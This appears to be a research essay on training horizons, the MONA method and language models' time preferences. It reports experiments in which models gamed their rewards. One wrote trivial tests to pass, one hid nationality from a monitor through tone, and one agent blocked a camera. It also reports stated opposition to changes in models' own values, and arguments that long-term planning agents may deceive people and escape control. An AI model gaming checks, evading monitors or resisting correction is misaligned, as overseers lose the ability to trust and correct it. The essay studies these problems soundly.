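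The argument from penalties is strong only for goals that lower the reward during training, and many beyond-episode goals may never lower it. A model whose goal is for its code to work next year may write the same code as one whose goal is to pass today's tests. Both goals are training-compatible in Krakovna and Kramar's sense, so the rewards alone can't determine which one the model learns.

### Training one step at a time

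Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) shorten the incentivized episode. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each step only on that step's own reward, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0. This reward can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer in advance.

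Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to get a high reward in a way the designers would not want. They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both so that only the horizon differed.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming task and then a solution. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the solution depended on how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, and its code did badly on the researchers' own tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

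In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality on the application greatly lowered the score of the ordinarily trained model but hardly affected that of the model trained with MONA.

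One experiment varied the agent's horizon directly in a small grid world. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and score twice. An agent with a one-step horizon and accurate approval pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task well.

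The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens later. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based it on the loan decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the model again learned to secretly encode nationality in its summaries. The method also can't prevent a hack that fits within one step, such as hard-coding the answers to tests, and it may rule out good strategies that no overseer would recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

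These experiments are good evidence that the training horizon affects which plans a model learns within an episode, and weaker evidence about its goals. The method removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, but a model could still pursue one for other reasons, such as a character developers gave it in other training.

### Choices between money now and money later

Some researchers measure time preferences by asking language models to choose between money now and money later. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as highly as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000 for a delay of one year, the weight of a reward one year away is 0.5.

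The discount weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o closely followed the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt) known from studies of humans, and an exponential curve fitted poorly. Larger models fitted the hyperbolic curve better. The main analysis excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve.

GPT-4o's discount curve is hyperbolic, which imitation of human text explains better than a constant γ adopted from training. A constant γ should produce an exponential curve, or a flat one at γ = 1. A hyperbolic curve with a large k falls steeply at first, so the shape alone doesn't show that larger models give considerable weight to the future, although Mazeika and colleagues take it as a sign that they do.

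The time units don't match either. Suppose a model trained with γ = 0.95 per turn applied that factor to money, and each turn took a minute. It would value $100 in an hour at less than $5 now, and it wouldn't wait a month for money at any realistic interest rate.

The results vary between models and tests. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models it tested were more patient than people, with a hyperbolic discount rate k below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. If k is measured per day, $100 in 100 days would be worth at least $67 now to those models and about $43 to people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports no consistent discounting pattern in most of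 its models.

Newer models tend to be more consistent. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month to five years. A single annual interest rate described each model's answers fairly well, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The other 15 models also made at least 90% of choices correctly when the prompt specified an interest rate, so they can apply a time preference they are given.

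A model that chooses consistently can still reason poorly about deadlines. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases.

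Researchers can change these preferences without further training, so the γ used in training stays the same. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) used future-oriented prompts to shift two reasoning models' choices towards later rewards. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) made Qwen3-32B more or less patient by adding a vector to its activations.

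All these studies measure stated choices. The model receives no money, and it may be predicting what a typical person would choose or what would suit a user. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that answers to preference questions become more human-like as models become larger or more advanced, which fits this explanation. The answers may predict what financial advice a model gives, but they don't show whether it would give up success on its current task for a result after the episode.

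Some of the other questions Mazeika and colleagues asked are closer to that issue. Larger models were more opposed to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, but also more opposed to future changes in their own values. These too are stated preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results don't show that current models actively resist such changes.

### Memory and training after deployment

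Carlsmith generally assumes that advanced models will continue to train on samples of their conversations with users. Training then has no fixed end date to limit the incentivized episode, but the episode's length still depends on which rewards affect the update for each action. If training scores each conversation separately, the incentivized episode can still be one conversation.

The same applies to an agent that keeps notes between tasks. Suppose it can spend 5 of its 50 turns writing notes that would help with the next task. If training credits each task's reward only to that task's turns, the notes get no credit, just as cooperation got none in Krueger and colleagues' game. If engineers instead add up the rewards over a series of tasks, the notes are credited too, and the whole series becomes the incentivized episode. Yin and colleagues' search agent already works this way within one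 attempt, because its summaries share the credit for the final answer.

An outer loop that selects agents by their results over many tasks could also favour note-taking. Some algorithms might favour it through correlation, since an agent that usually writes notes tends to start with useful ones.

The essay *Two notions of a goal* contrasts agents whose training stops before deployment with continual learners, which keep learning as they act. Agents of the first kind can use memory to carry a plan from one conversation to the next, but later rewards don't change their weights. Later rewards can also change a continual learner's goals, so a time-horizon test done before deployment may become outdated.

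### Identifying long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that what they call long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable ones. They propose prohibiting developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, tightly controlling the resources needed to build them, and making reporting mandatory.

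γ would be a poor way for a regulator to identify these agents. A rule covering systems with γ of at least 0.99 would include a simulated robot with a horizon of seconds and a model trained to write short summaries. It would miss an agent trained with MONA at γ = 0, even if the overseer approved steps towards a goal years away. Developers could also avoid the rule by redefining a step, since a low γ per turn, like Kevin's, can be equivalent to a very high γ per token.

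The incentivized episode's length in calendar time is more informative. If training depends on results a year later, it directly rewards year-long plans. However, Carlsmith describes two ways to build a long-term agent without long episodes. Developers could reward a model immediately for decisions they expect to raise profits over the next year, instead of waiting a year for each result. They could also combine several models into one agent without training any of them on the long-term outcome.

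A model that makes long-term plans doesn't necessarily care about what happens after the training episode. It can write a good one-year business plan while aiming only at the user's immediate approval. Carlsmith considers such a model quite a bit safer than one that pursues the one-year result, provided the user can tell good plans from bad ones.

*Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. This criterion depends on how an agent is used rather than how its model was trained, so it could cover agents whose models were trained on short episodes. It could also cover harmless long jobs, such as converting a large archive of files.

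Developers could report the longest delay after which a result can still change a model's weights, along with any selection between models based on later results. They could also report how far ahead graders look when they score an action. This information would help a regulator judge what long-term behaviour the training rewards, but it wouldn't reveal whether a model had developed a goal that extends beyond the episode without being directly rewarded for it.
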